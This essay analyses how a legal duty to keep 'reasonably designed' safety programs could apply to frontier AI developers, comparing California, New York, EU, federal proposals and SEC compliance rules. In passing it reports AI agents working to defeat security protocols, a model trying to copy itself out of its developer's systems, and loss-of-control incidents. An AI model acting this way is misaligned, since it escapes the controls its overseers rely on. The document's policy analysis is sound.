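# What a "Reasonably Designed" Safety Standard Would Demand of Frontier AI Developers

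## What a process-based duty is and why it is proposed for frontier AI

In September 2026, a group of US senators was negotiating a law that would require AI companies to show that they take reasonable precautions against harm from their products. Rozen (2026) reported in the Reuters article *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the proposal would let the commerce secretary ask a developer for proof of its precautions and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

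A process-based duty legally requires a firm to run a sound system for preventing a harm, but lets the firm choose what the system contains. Regulators and courts judge that choice. US securities regulators have enforced such duties for decades, data protection authorities have their own version, and negligence law rests on a similar idea. It is less clear whether anyone could enforce one against an AI company, because no statute sets how dangerous a model may become or which safeguards it needs.

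Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) gives Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as examples. Statutes usually identify these developers by the computing power they use for training, and sometimes by revenue or spending. Frontier AI statutes define and aim to prevent catastrophic risk, meaning mass-casualty or very costly harm.

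A developer's safety framework is the document that describes how it assesses and reduces that risk. Its safety program is what it actually does, through its staff, tests, controls, records and decisions. Frameworks commonly contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer commits to strengthen its safeguards or halt. For example, a threshold might be the ability to enable a non-expert to design and make a biological weapon. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists this ability among its examples of dangerous capabilities.

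### Four ways to regulate a hazard

A legislature that wants a delivery company's vans to hit fewer people can prescribe a technique, such as anti-lock brakes on every van. It can prescribe a result, requiring every van to stop from 55 miles per hour within a set distance, whatever its brakes. It can prescribe a process, requiring the company to study where and why its drivers crash, write a plan to reduce the danger, carry it out and revise it at regular intervals. Or it can wait until a van hits someone and then make the company pay.

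The scheme behind these options comes from the US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), which sorts regulations by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they target one link in a chain of causes or the whole problem. Rules on brakes and stopping distances each target a single link. Safety plan requirements and liability rules both address crashes as a whole, the first by commanding a means and the second by commanding an end. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who presented the framework, gives "Establish and execute a safety management program" as an example of a process-based command.

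The table below applies the same options to AI. Its technique and result entries adapt examples in *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a chapter written mainly at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute in Oxford.

| Approach | Delivery company | Frontier developer | What an enforcer has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Fit anti-lock brakes | Train models on human ratings of their answers | The technique is missing |
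| Result | Stop from 55 mph within a set distance | Keep successful attempts to defeat a model's safeguards below a set rate | The product fails the test |
| Process | Study crashes, write a plan, carry it out, revise it | Assess catastrophic risks, run a safety program, revise it | The program is absent, ignored or inadequate |
| Liability after harm | Compensate the people your vans injure | Compensate the people your models injure | Harm, its cause and usually fault |

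Liability also has supporters in Congress. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers. Liability works tolerably well for van crashes, since the company can usually pay and will probably drive more carefully afterwards. But a company that helps to cause a mass-casualty event may be unable to pay, and nobody can undo the harm. This is the main reason to want a duty that applies before harm occurs.

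### Rules and standards

Lawmakers can write any of these commands more or less precisely. "Drive no faster than 55 miles per hour" is a rule, because the legislature settles what it requires before anyone drives. "Drive reasonably" is a standard, because a court settles what it required after the driver has chosen a speed. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that this timing is the only difference between rules and standards, and that a law's level of detail is a separate matter.

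Kaplow's analysis is economic. With a rule, the lawmaker determines a safe speed once, in advance. With a standard, drivers have to guess what a court would hold, and the court has to determine what speed was safe when a case arrives. Rules therefore cost more to write and standards cost more to use, so which is cheaper overall depends on how often people will use the law. Suppose a rule costs *R* more to write than a standard, and each application of the standard costs *d* more than an application of the rule. Over *n* applications, the rule is cheaper when *n* × *d* is greater than *R*. With invented figures of $1 million for *R* and $50 for *d*, the rule pays for itself after 20,000 applications, a number the drivers of a large city will pass in a morning. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to do what the law requires when they can learn what that is at little expense, which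 is a further advantage of rules.

A law on frontier AI would apply to few cases, because only a handful of companies train these models and each makes a limited number of major releases. This makes a standard look cheaper than a detailed rule, and a standard also lets a judge or regulator use knowledge that the legislature did not have. But the cost comparison assumes that judgment after the event comes soon enough to be useful, which it would not in a catastrophe. A process-based duty partly addresses this problem because a regulator can examine a company's precautions before they fail.

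Whether a duty is process-based is a separate question from whether it is a standard. A process command can be a rule, such as "revise the safety plan every January". A duty to have "reasonably designed" policies is a process command in the form of a standard, and most of the difficulty of enforcing it comes from its being a standard.

### The parts of the duty

US securities regulation often states the duty in standard wording: the firm must adopt and implement written policies reasonably designed to prevent X. A firm that meets most of these requirements can still break the law by failing one of them.

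A company *adopts* a policy when someone with authority makes it binding. If the delivery company's safety manager drafts a policy on rest breaks but the directors never approve it, the company has not adopted it. To *implement* the policy, the company has to schedule the breaks, train the dispatchers, check the logs and deal with any depot manager who ignores the breaks. Because the policy is *written*, an outside inspector can compare it with the logs and see whether the breaks happened, without needing a theory of road safety.

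To decide whether a policy is *reasonably designed*, the inspector has to judge whether it suits this company's business and risks. A plan that works for daytime couriers may be useless for a firm whose drivers work winter nights. The plan need not be perfect, so a crash does not by itself prove a breach. But a company with a hopeless plan is in breach even in a year without crashes. The words *reasonably designed* supply the adequacy requirement, which is that the plan be good enough. Without them, the company could comply with any plan it wrote down and followed.

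*Prevent* states the plan's aim, which is different from recording crashes or compensating victims quickly. *X* is the harm. In securities law, X is often a violation of another legal rule, such as the ban on insider trading, so a firm writing its policies can look up what it has to prevent. A crash is an event, as is a catastrophe that an AI model helps to cause, so a frontier developer would have no comparable body of rules to consult. Its duty would depend more on the meaning of "reasonably designed" than a stockbroker's does.

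### Why fixed thresholds are hard to write

A legislature could avoid much of this uncertainty by putting limits in the statute, but it would first have to choose a quantity to limit. For example, it could ban training runs above a certain size, or the release of models that score above a certain mark on a test of bioweapons knowledge.

The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup> operations to identify models that carry extra obligations, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used 10<sup>26</sup>. Schuett and colleagues point out that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. The link between compute and capability also weakens over time, because better methods achieve the same capability with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates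 that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need only 10<sup>25</sup> in somewhere between seven months and two years.

Researchers do not know the rate precisely enough for a statute to lower its number on a schedule. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a 5-fold yearly gain based on Meta's first LLaMA models and a 4-fold gain based on LLaMA 2, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 2 to 10 and 1 to 10. The second interval includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

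Developers can also add capability without adding much to the training compute that the law counts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways to do so. A developer can let a model use more computation while it works on an answer, train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), or fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1 percent of the original training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats extra computation at the answering stage as the dominant source of new capability at the frontier. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

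Limiting capability directly would remove one of the two proxies, but somebody would have to write a test for it. Anderljung and colleagues conceded in 2023 that it was unclear where the line for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" lay, and that their own definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for regulatory use. Tests also go out of date. Developers can train towards a published test, users can discover techniques after release that make a model more capable than it was when it passed, and an inspector learns nothing from a test on which every new model gets full marks. Safeguards go out of date too. For several years developers taught models to refuse harmful requests mainly by training on human ratings. Schuett and colleagues note that by 2024 research suggested intervening on a model's internal representations might work better, but a statute that required the older technique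 would have held developers to it.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, make the broadest case for process duties. A regulator who sets a fixed limit has to know the right action or outcome in advance, and they think AI is too varied and changes too quickly for that. For example, a ban on using race as a variable does little good if a model learns to discriminate using postal codes. They accept that an AI-assisted braking system can face the same test as any other brakes, because its task is narrow. No comparable test exists for a model that people use for thousands of purposes. But Coglianese and Crum write about all AI, from hiring software to self-driving cars, while frontier statutes concern a few companies and a short list of harms, so their argument from variety is weaker at the frontier. Their argument from the pace of change still applies in full.

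### The case for fixed limits

Compute became the favourite measure for good reasons. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that regulators can count compute, detect it and deny people access to it, and that its supply depends on a small number of chip manufacturers. A developer also knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. With a fixed threshold such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations, courts do not have to decide afterwards whether the amount used was reasonable.

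The erosion of thresholds is also a stronger argument for updating them than for abandoning them. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments must lower the threshold as methods improve, and that compute-based control would become infeasible only later, for example if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. An agency with power to revise the figure could keep it useful for some time. A process-based duty can have the same problem, because if a statute defines frontier developers by training compute, neither the duty nor the statute's other requirements would cover a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

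A standard also gives a company more benefit of the doubt than a prohibition does. The company can argue that a further safeguard was unreasonable, which it cannot do under a prohibition, and it knows its own costs and models better than any official. A fixed limit will sometimes stop a harmless model, which is a real loss, but a legislature might sensibly accept that loss where allowing a dangerous model could kill a great many people.

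Schuett and colleagues prefer principles for now, but would lean towards rules if officials could specify adequate safety measures, people outside the companies could improve on those measures about as well as the companies can, and legal certainty were a main aim of the policy. Laboratory biosafety seems to meet the first condition. The US manual assigns biological agents to levels and prescribes containment for each, down to the position of the handwashing sinks. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the manual's levels. But the manual draws on long experience of which barriers contain which organisms, and nobody yet has comparable experience with frontier models.

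### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* was an early proposal to combine principles and rules by using them in sequence. Schuett and colleagues would have legislators start with broad principles, such as requiring developers to reduce the risks from frontier systems to an acceptable level, and replace them with rules as best practices emerge. They would allow some rules from the start. Of the nine safety practices they examined, reporting was already suited to rules because a regulator can list the information it wants about a model. Controls against misuse and audits of training data were not ready for rules, and the researchers warned even voluntary standards bodies against specifying these practices in too much detail.

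Under their scheme, developers could interpret the principles themselves but would be closely supervised. Before deployment, a company might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Independent evaluators would test models for dangerous capabilities and check whether developers follow their own policies. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Governments would urgently need to hire people able to judge what they found there.

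The authors set out seven assumptions and accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of them is wrong. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest and that these companies are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty. Finally, they assume that regulators have limited expertise and information but can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.

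The assumption about incentives does not clearly favour either principles or rules, as Schuett and colleagues admit, because a company that would interpret a principle to suit itself might also game a rule. The argument is weakest in its assumptions about regulators. Schuett and colleagues consider it "significantly easier" to assess safety practices than to specify them, and they add that officials can call on outside experts. This is plausible for gross failures, such as a developer that ran no tests, but less so when it is a close call whether a particular set of safeguards is enough. In such cases, an official who could not have specified a good program may also fail to recognise a poor one, especially if the company holds most of the evidence.

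Their comparison with nuclear power suggests that much depends on expertise. US nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from concrete rules towards principles. It could start with rules because the government had in-house experts to write them. The authors say that in 2024, many of the leading AI safety researchers worked for the developers.

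## What frontier AI laws and bills require, and what they leave to the developer

Most frontier AI laws and bills require a developer to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. Fewer require the framework to be adequate. Two American legislatures have passed bills that do, California's in 2024 and New York's in 2025. California's governor vetoed the first, and New York amended the second to remove the requirement before it took effect. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes a similar pattern across the states, in which the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

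### California's move from reasonable care to disclosure

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. Developers would also have had to write a safety protocol with enough protections to meet that duty, so a court could have found a developer in breach even if it faithfully followed an inadequate protocol. According to the California Legislature's summary, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the attorney general could have asked for the unredacted report. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) adds that developers would have had to keep the ability to shut their models down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he said it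 singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether people would use them in risky settings.

California enacted SB 53 a year later, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. According to the text reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including setting capability thresholds, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and managing the risks of models it uses only internally.

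This comes close to the wording of US securities regulation but omits the words "reasonably designed." One of the ten topics is how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the developer decides for itself what is adequate. The legislature declared in the statute's opening findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. A finding explains why a legislature acted and can help a court interpret unclear wording, but it does not create a duty. The attorney general therefore cannot fine a developer under SB 53 simply for lacking due care.

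The attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a false statement that the statute forbids, fails to report a safety incident, or fails to comply with its own framework (statute quoted in Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

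Earlier drafts of SB 53 were somewhat tougher. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill's supporters dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, to address opponents' concerns. Those audits would have checked whether developers followed their own protocols, so even the stronger draft did not require the protocols to be adequate. The committee also contrasted the bill with SB 1047 on shutdown, noting that SB 53 at that stage required a developer to disclose information about its ability to shut a model down, but not to have that ability.

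### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to have reasonable safety protocols and safeguards, and would have barred them from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) praised this adequacy requirement in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended version largely follows SB 53. Its maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million.

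The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen identify two main differences from California's law: developers must report incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California generally allows, and their frameworks must be more detailed. Requiring more detail makes it harder for developers to use evasive wording, but a safeguard described in great detail can still be poor.

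Illinois has also enacted a framework law. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi, 2026), counts it among the laws that SB 53 inspired. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's later blueprint for federal legislation, treats the state framework laws as necessary steps but concludes that they do not guarantee adequate frameworks.

### Whether a weak framework would satisfy SB 53

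In its 2025 brief, ARI argued that a company could comply with the California law by publishing a framework that amounted to "we do essentially nothing", and that it could discard any commitment by publishing an updated policy.

The first charge is probably overstated. A framework has to describe how the developer approaches "applying mitigations" based on its assessments, and the attorney general could argue that a company that applies none has no approach to describe. But very little mitigation would be enough. For example, a framework could say that the developer gives each new model one multiple-choice biology test and adds a warning to the terms of use if the score is above 90 percent. That framework would describe a threshold, an assessment and a mitigation. If the developer covered the other topics just as minimally and followed its framework, it would be hard to identify any wording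 in the statute that it had violated.

The second charge is largely right, although timing matters. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, and doesn't need anyone's approval. Suppose a developer has a model that fails a safety test its framework requires for release. If it releases the model on 1 March and rewrites the framework on 10 March, it has broken the framework in force at the time of release, and the attorney general can still seek a penalty. If it instead rewrites the framework on 28 February, it can release the model the next day and has until 30 March to publish the new version and justification. The company might argue that it complied throughout, and the attorney general would find no clear answer to that in the statute.

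Because the law punishes broken promises, it also gives developers an incentive to reduce their legal risk by promising less. The attorney general can check a commitment to halt at a stated test score much more easily than a commitment to "take appropriate steps." If a developer discovers a serious risk in a model already on the market, SB 53 requires it to reduce the risk only as far as its own framework does.

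Some of this would matter less if public criticism restrained developers. Researchers, and perhaps customers and its own staff, would ridicule a company that published the biology-test framework. But a company under commercial pressure can make smaller retreats, such as raising a threshold slightly or making a firm commitment conditional, and it will have a plausible justification for each.

### The case for disclosure

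Defenders of SB 53 mostly accept that it has no adequacy requirement and argue that leaving one out was right for now. Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may lock in ineffective policies while delay leaves people exposed to serious risks. The report presents SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because developers design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it, officials check their claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws. *What is California's AI safety law*, from Brookings, similarly argues for starting with structured transparency, which builds the evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology.

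The ban on false statements gives this argument some legal force. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. So a company with a weak program must at least avoid describing it as strong. Kodama and Chen explain that the law protects California staff who report false statements or breaches of a published framework, so employees can help expose a lie. However, the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that sincerely overrates its safeguards may well avoid a penalty.

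The argument also depends on officials being able to check what companies publish. ARI pointed out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the attorney general to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. ARI cited the expert report that Newsom commissioned before SB 53, which warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the statute against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment.

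Events since then partly support each side. California's government is proposing stronger rules less than a year after SB 53 took effect, which is roughly the sequence its defenders had in mind. But much of the evidence that prompted the change did not come from the statute. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met SB 53's reporting threshold, and much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary reports. A law meant to generate evidence should have captured those incidents. This gap is easier to fix than the lack of an adequacy requirement, because a legislature can widen the list of reportable events without deciding how safe a model has to be.

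### The European Union's stronger wording

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to act as well as disclose. They must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public, and ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity. These duties generally apply from a training compute threshold one-tenth of that in SB 53. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

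Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have signed the safety chapter of a Code of Practice that explains how to comply. Meta declined. Signing is optional, but companies that don't sign have to show the European Commission that they have "alternative adequate means of compliance". In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission suggests that these companies compare their measures with the Code's and warns them to expect more requests for information.

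The Code sets a minimum standard for security but leaves the choice of measures to each signatory. Each signatory sets a goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. The goal must cover at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. Insiders include a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. The signatory must then adopt measures appropriate to meet the goal. A developer could openly state under SB 53 that it guards only against amateur hackers, but that goal would be too low for the Code. A signatory with a suitable goal would also breach the Code if its defences could not achieve it.

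The Code's testing requirements are also more specific than anything in SB 53. Evaluators need adequate model access, staff, computing power and time, and the Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days before release. Independent outside evaluators should test each new model unless it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. Yet the central judgment remains partly with the company. Signatories commit to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, but each writes and justifies its own criteria.

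Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that the Commission would begin enforcement in August 2026. If so, officials have had about four months to start settling what "adequate" and "appropriate" mean. Until they do, a developer has the Code's text but no body of decisions about how much it must do to comply.

### The FRONTIER Act

In the US Congress, the most detailed proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte with text dated July. Its framework duty copies much of California's SB 53, including its verbs. The bill adds three things that SB 53 lacks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would issue minimum requirements for frameworks. An outside auditor would check every year whether each large developer had substantially complied with its own framework. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion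 of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to assess whether their framework and safety program are adequate.

The bill defines adequate mitigation, which few other proposals attempt. Mitigation is adequate if it ensures that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In its simplest form, the test is whether *B* > *p* × *L*, where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* is the chance of catastrophe and *L* is the loss it would cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has expected benefits of $300 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, which is less than the expected benefit, so the model passes.

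The model would also pass the FRONTIER Act's test if the developer had refused to spend $50 million on a safeguard that would halve the risk. That safeguard would have saved $50 billion in expected losses, a thousand times its cost. The refusal would breach a duty to take reasonable precautions, because such a duty covers the next safeguard the developer could add. The Act's definition instead compares the model's total benefit with its total risk, so it allows the most risk to developers who expect the most benefit from their models. Nobody can measure *p* with much confidence, and developers will usually estimate *B* themselves.

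The bill also leaves unclear what would happen to a developer that failed the test. If the IVO recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to tell it what it has done or intends to do about them. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on that response, and the developer sends a report to the Under Secretary. The penalties for this part of the bill, up to $1 million per violation per day, cover failures such as not hiring an IVO, denying it access or not filing the report. They do not expressly cover a developer that meets these requirements but leaves the problem uncorrected. The Under Secretary could narrow this gap, since the bill calls for regulations on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

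If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use, and the order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. An IVO that finds such a risk would have to refer it within 72 hours. When a safety program is inadequate but catastrophe is not imminent, the bill relies mainly on assessment and publicity.

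The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the 10<sup>26</sup> compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law if better training methods made the threshold too high.

### The Senate talks and the ARI blueprint

The Senate's proposed duty of care would put an adequacy requirement directly on developers. Rozen reported in September that Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar were discussing a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a model it considers unsafe. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, had also weighed in. The measure would also stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws, so a vague federal duty could displace more specific state ones. President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules because he considers existing powers sufficient.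 By 8 December, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026) described Congress as seemingly unable to compromise.

Although there is no federal statute, the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models on criteria that it has not specified, according to ARI's blueprint. If so, developers already face a standard of sorts but have no text to consult.

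ARI would have a federal regulator define adequacy and revise the definition on a fixed cycle. The minimum standards would draw on companies' published commitments, government testing and independent research. Each version would have to give the public at least as much protection as the previous one. The standards could also go beyond existing practice, so if one company showed that a stronger measure worked, the regulator could require it of everyone in the next cycle. This resembles the move from principles to rules that Schuett and colleagues recommended.

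The blueprint distinguishes two kinds of checks that other proposals tend to conflate. *Compliance assurance* means checking whether a developer follows its framework, and ARI would eventually let accredited private bodies do some of this work. *Adequacy assurance* means checking whether the framework meets the federal minimum, a judgment ARI would always leave to the government. Passing either check would not give a developer a safe harbor from liability under other laws.

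ARI also argues that if the regulator and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment should stop until they resolve the dispute. This would remove the advantage a developer gets from releasing first and arguing later. But it would also make a regulator's mistaken objections very expensive, and regulators who know less than the companies will sometimes make them.

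### California's proposals for 2027

California began to reconsider its own law in September 2026, when Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order followed reports that people had tried to use AI products to create bioweapons and that AI agents had worked to defeat security protocols. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that it revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

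The resulting report appeared on 18 November. In the announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California endorsed recommendations that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline safety standards. Independent bodies would test models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. State-set standards would be a clear break with SB 53, but these are recommendations, and their strength would depend on standards nobody has yet written.

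Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December. It would require developers to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. Developers would have 24 hours to report critical incidents, or one hour if lives were in imminent danger. State-assigned evaluators would work inside large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders. Bauer-Kahan calls these provisions "substantive requirements", but her summary lists duties to assess, report and submit to oversight and doesn't state a level of safety that a model must reach.

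AB 1 would also cover more models. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly supports the bill, reports that it lowers the compute threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> operations and treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. California's attorney general is a formal co-sponsor, which is rare and matters because the same office enforces SB 53.

On the same day, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would set numerical limits rather than a process-based duty. It would limit the share of computing power that developers can devote to AI research and might limit how fast capabilities advance, and officials would adjust the figures over time. Mowshowitz supports this bill too, though he says that a year ago his worries about poor implementation would have stopped him.

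The table shows where each instrument stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Must the safety program be good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes: reasonable care against unreasonable risk |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No: the developer must publish a framework and follow it |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Amended before taking effect | Yes: reasonable safeguards and no unreasonable risk |
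| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, but the framework must be more detailed than in California |
| Illinois statute | Enacted | No guarantee of adequacy, according to ARI |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | In force, with enforcement due from August 2026 | Yes, though signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Partly: IVOs assess adequacy at the largest developers, but penalties attach mainly to procedure |
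| Senate duty of care | Under negotiation, with no agreement | Yes, with "reasonable" still undefined |
| ARI blueprint | Advocacy proposal | Yes: a regulator defines the minimum and raises it over time |
| California's November report | Recommendations | Yes: the state would set baseline standards |
| California AB 1 | Introduced in December 2026 | Not expressly, in its author's summary: developers must assess risk and accept oversight |

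## How the US securities regulator enforces "reasonably designed" policies

Since October 2004, US investment advisers have been subject to the kind of adequacy requirement that California and New York left out of their AI laws. An investment adviser is a firm that manages other people's money or tells them how to invest it. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 206(4)-7 bars registered advisers from giving advice without written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent violations of the Investment Advisers Act. When the SEC adopted the rule, about 7,800 firms were registered, many with only one or two employees.

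### The parts of the rule

The SEC proposed the rule in February 2003, and a scandal later that year strengthened the case for it. Staff at several mutual fund managers had let favoured investors make rapid trades in fund shares at other investors' expense. The SEC adopted the rule that December. The adopting release, *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*, describes managers who let the trading continue over their own compliance staff's objections, because the investors brought them other business.

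An adviser must adopt and implement written policies. Under the release, it should first identify the conflicts of interest and other risks in its business, then write policies that address them. The policies should prevent violations, detect those that occur and correct them promptly. Some commenters thought prevention was unrealistic and asked for a duty to promote compliance instead. The SEC accepted that no policy would stop every violation, but kept prevention as a key objective.

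At least once a year, the adviser must review whether its policies are adequate and whether it is implementing them effectively. ARI's blueprint for AI separates the same two questions, but the SEC's rule requires the firm to answer both itself. The review should consider the past year's problems and any changes in the business or the law. If a brokerage buys the adviser, for example, the adviser should check whether its policies address the new incentive to send trades to its parent. A serious incident may call for an earlier review.

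The adviser must also name a chief compliance officer to administer the policies. According to the release, this person should know the Advisers Act and have enough seniority to make colleagues follow the policies. The adviser has to keep its policies and any records of its annual reviews for five years, so an SEC examiner can compare what it promised with what it did.

A companion rule for mutual funds protects the compliance officer better. The fund's board must approve the policies after finding that they are reasonably designed, only the board can remove the officer, and fund managers may not coerce or mislead the officer. The rule for advisers has none of these requirements. If a legislature copied the adviser rule for AI, a developer could appoint a safety officer whom the chief executive could dismiss.

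### What the SEC said, and declined to say, about content

The release lists ten topics that an adviser's policies should cover if they are relevant to its business. They include the accuracy of its advertisements and account statements, and how it divides investment opportunities among clients, chooses brokers, values clients' holdings, and would keep operating after a natural disaster. The list doesn't specify what the policy on any topic should contain. For example, it includes the valuation of holdings, but not which method to use or how often to check the results.

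The SEC said it stopped there because advisers are too varied for a single set of required elements. When some commenters asked for a template to help small firms, the SEC replied that any template would be very long and that each firm would still have to adapt it extensively. It expected a small adviser with few conflicts of interest to need much simpler policies than a firm with several lines of business.

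This reasoning applies only partly to frontier AI. A handful of companies that train similar models for similar purposes are far less varied than 7,800 advisers, so a regulator could more easily write common requirements for them. But the SEC knew a great deal about how advisers cheat or neglect their clients, so it could list ten topics with some confidence that it had not missed an important one.

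The SEC also considered making advisers hire outside experts to review their compliance. It decided against this but kept the option open in case the new rule proved too weak.

A firm can break the rule without harming anyone. The release states that failing to have adequate policies is a violation even if the firm breaks no other securities law, so that the SEC can act "before that failure has a chance to harm clients or investors."

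### How firms break the rule

Judge John Gallagher of the federal district court in eastern Pennsylvania gives the clearest judicial account of a breach in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Ambassador Advisors, LLC* (2021). By his account, the firm managed between $270 million and $490 million, mostly for individuals. It put clients into versions of mutual funds that charged an annual marketing fee, even when the clients were eligible for versions of the same funds without it. A broker passed 95 percent of its share of these fees to the firm's three owners, who received more than $1 million over about four years.

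Ambassador's compliance manual had no policy on disclosing this conflict of interest. Its only guidance on the duty to put clients first was that employees "must scrupulously avoid serving their own personal interests" ahead of clients' interests. Gallagher held that this sentence was not a policy because it gave employees no steps to take. The manual's only text on getting clients the best terms for their trades came from a brochure the firm had copied into it. The brochure said that most trades went through the broker Charles Schwab to keep costs down. In fact most did not, and the owners had a financial reason to use the broker that shared the fees with them.

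A frontier developer could fail in each of these ways. It might have no policy on the risks of models it uses only internally. It might tell staff in its framework to "prioritise safety" without specifying who can delay a release. Or it might copy the description of its testing from another company and not follow it.

The SEC's settled orders show the same faults and some others. The most common is having no adequate policy for a risk that the firm knows about or should know about. In August 2024 the SEC reached a $1.8 million settlement with Sound Point Capital Management, which manages funds that hold bundles of corporate loans. The SEC found that the firm lacked policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of confidential information, according to *SEC Order Provides Warning to Fund Managers with Access to CLO-Related MNPI* by Kaplan, Tuttle and colleagues.

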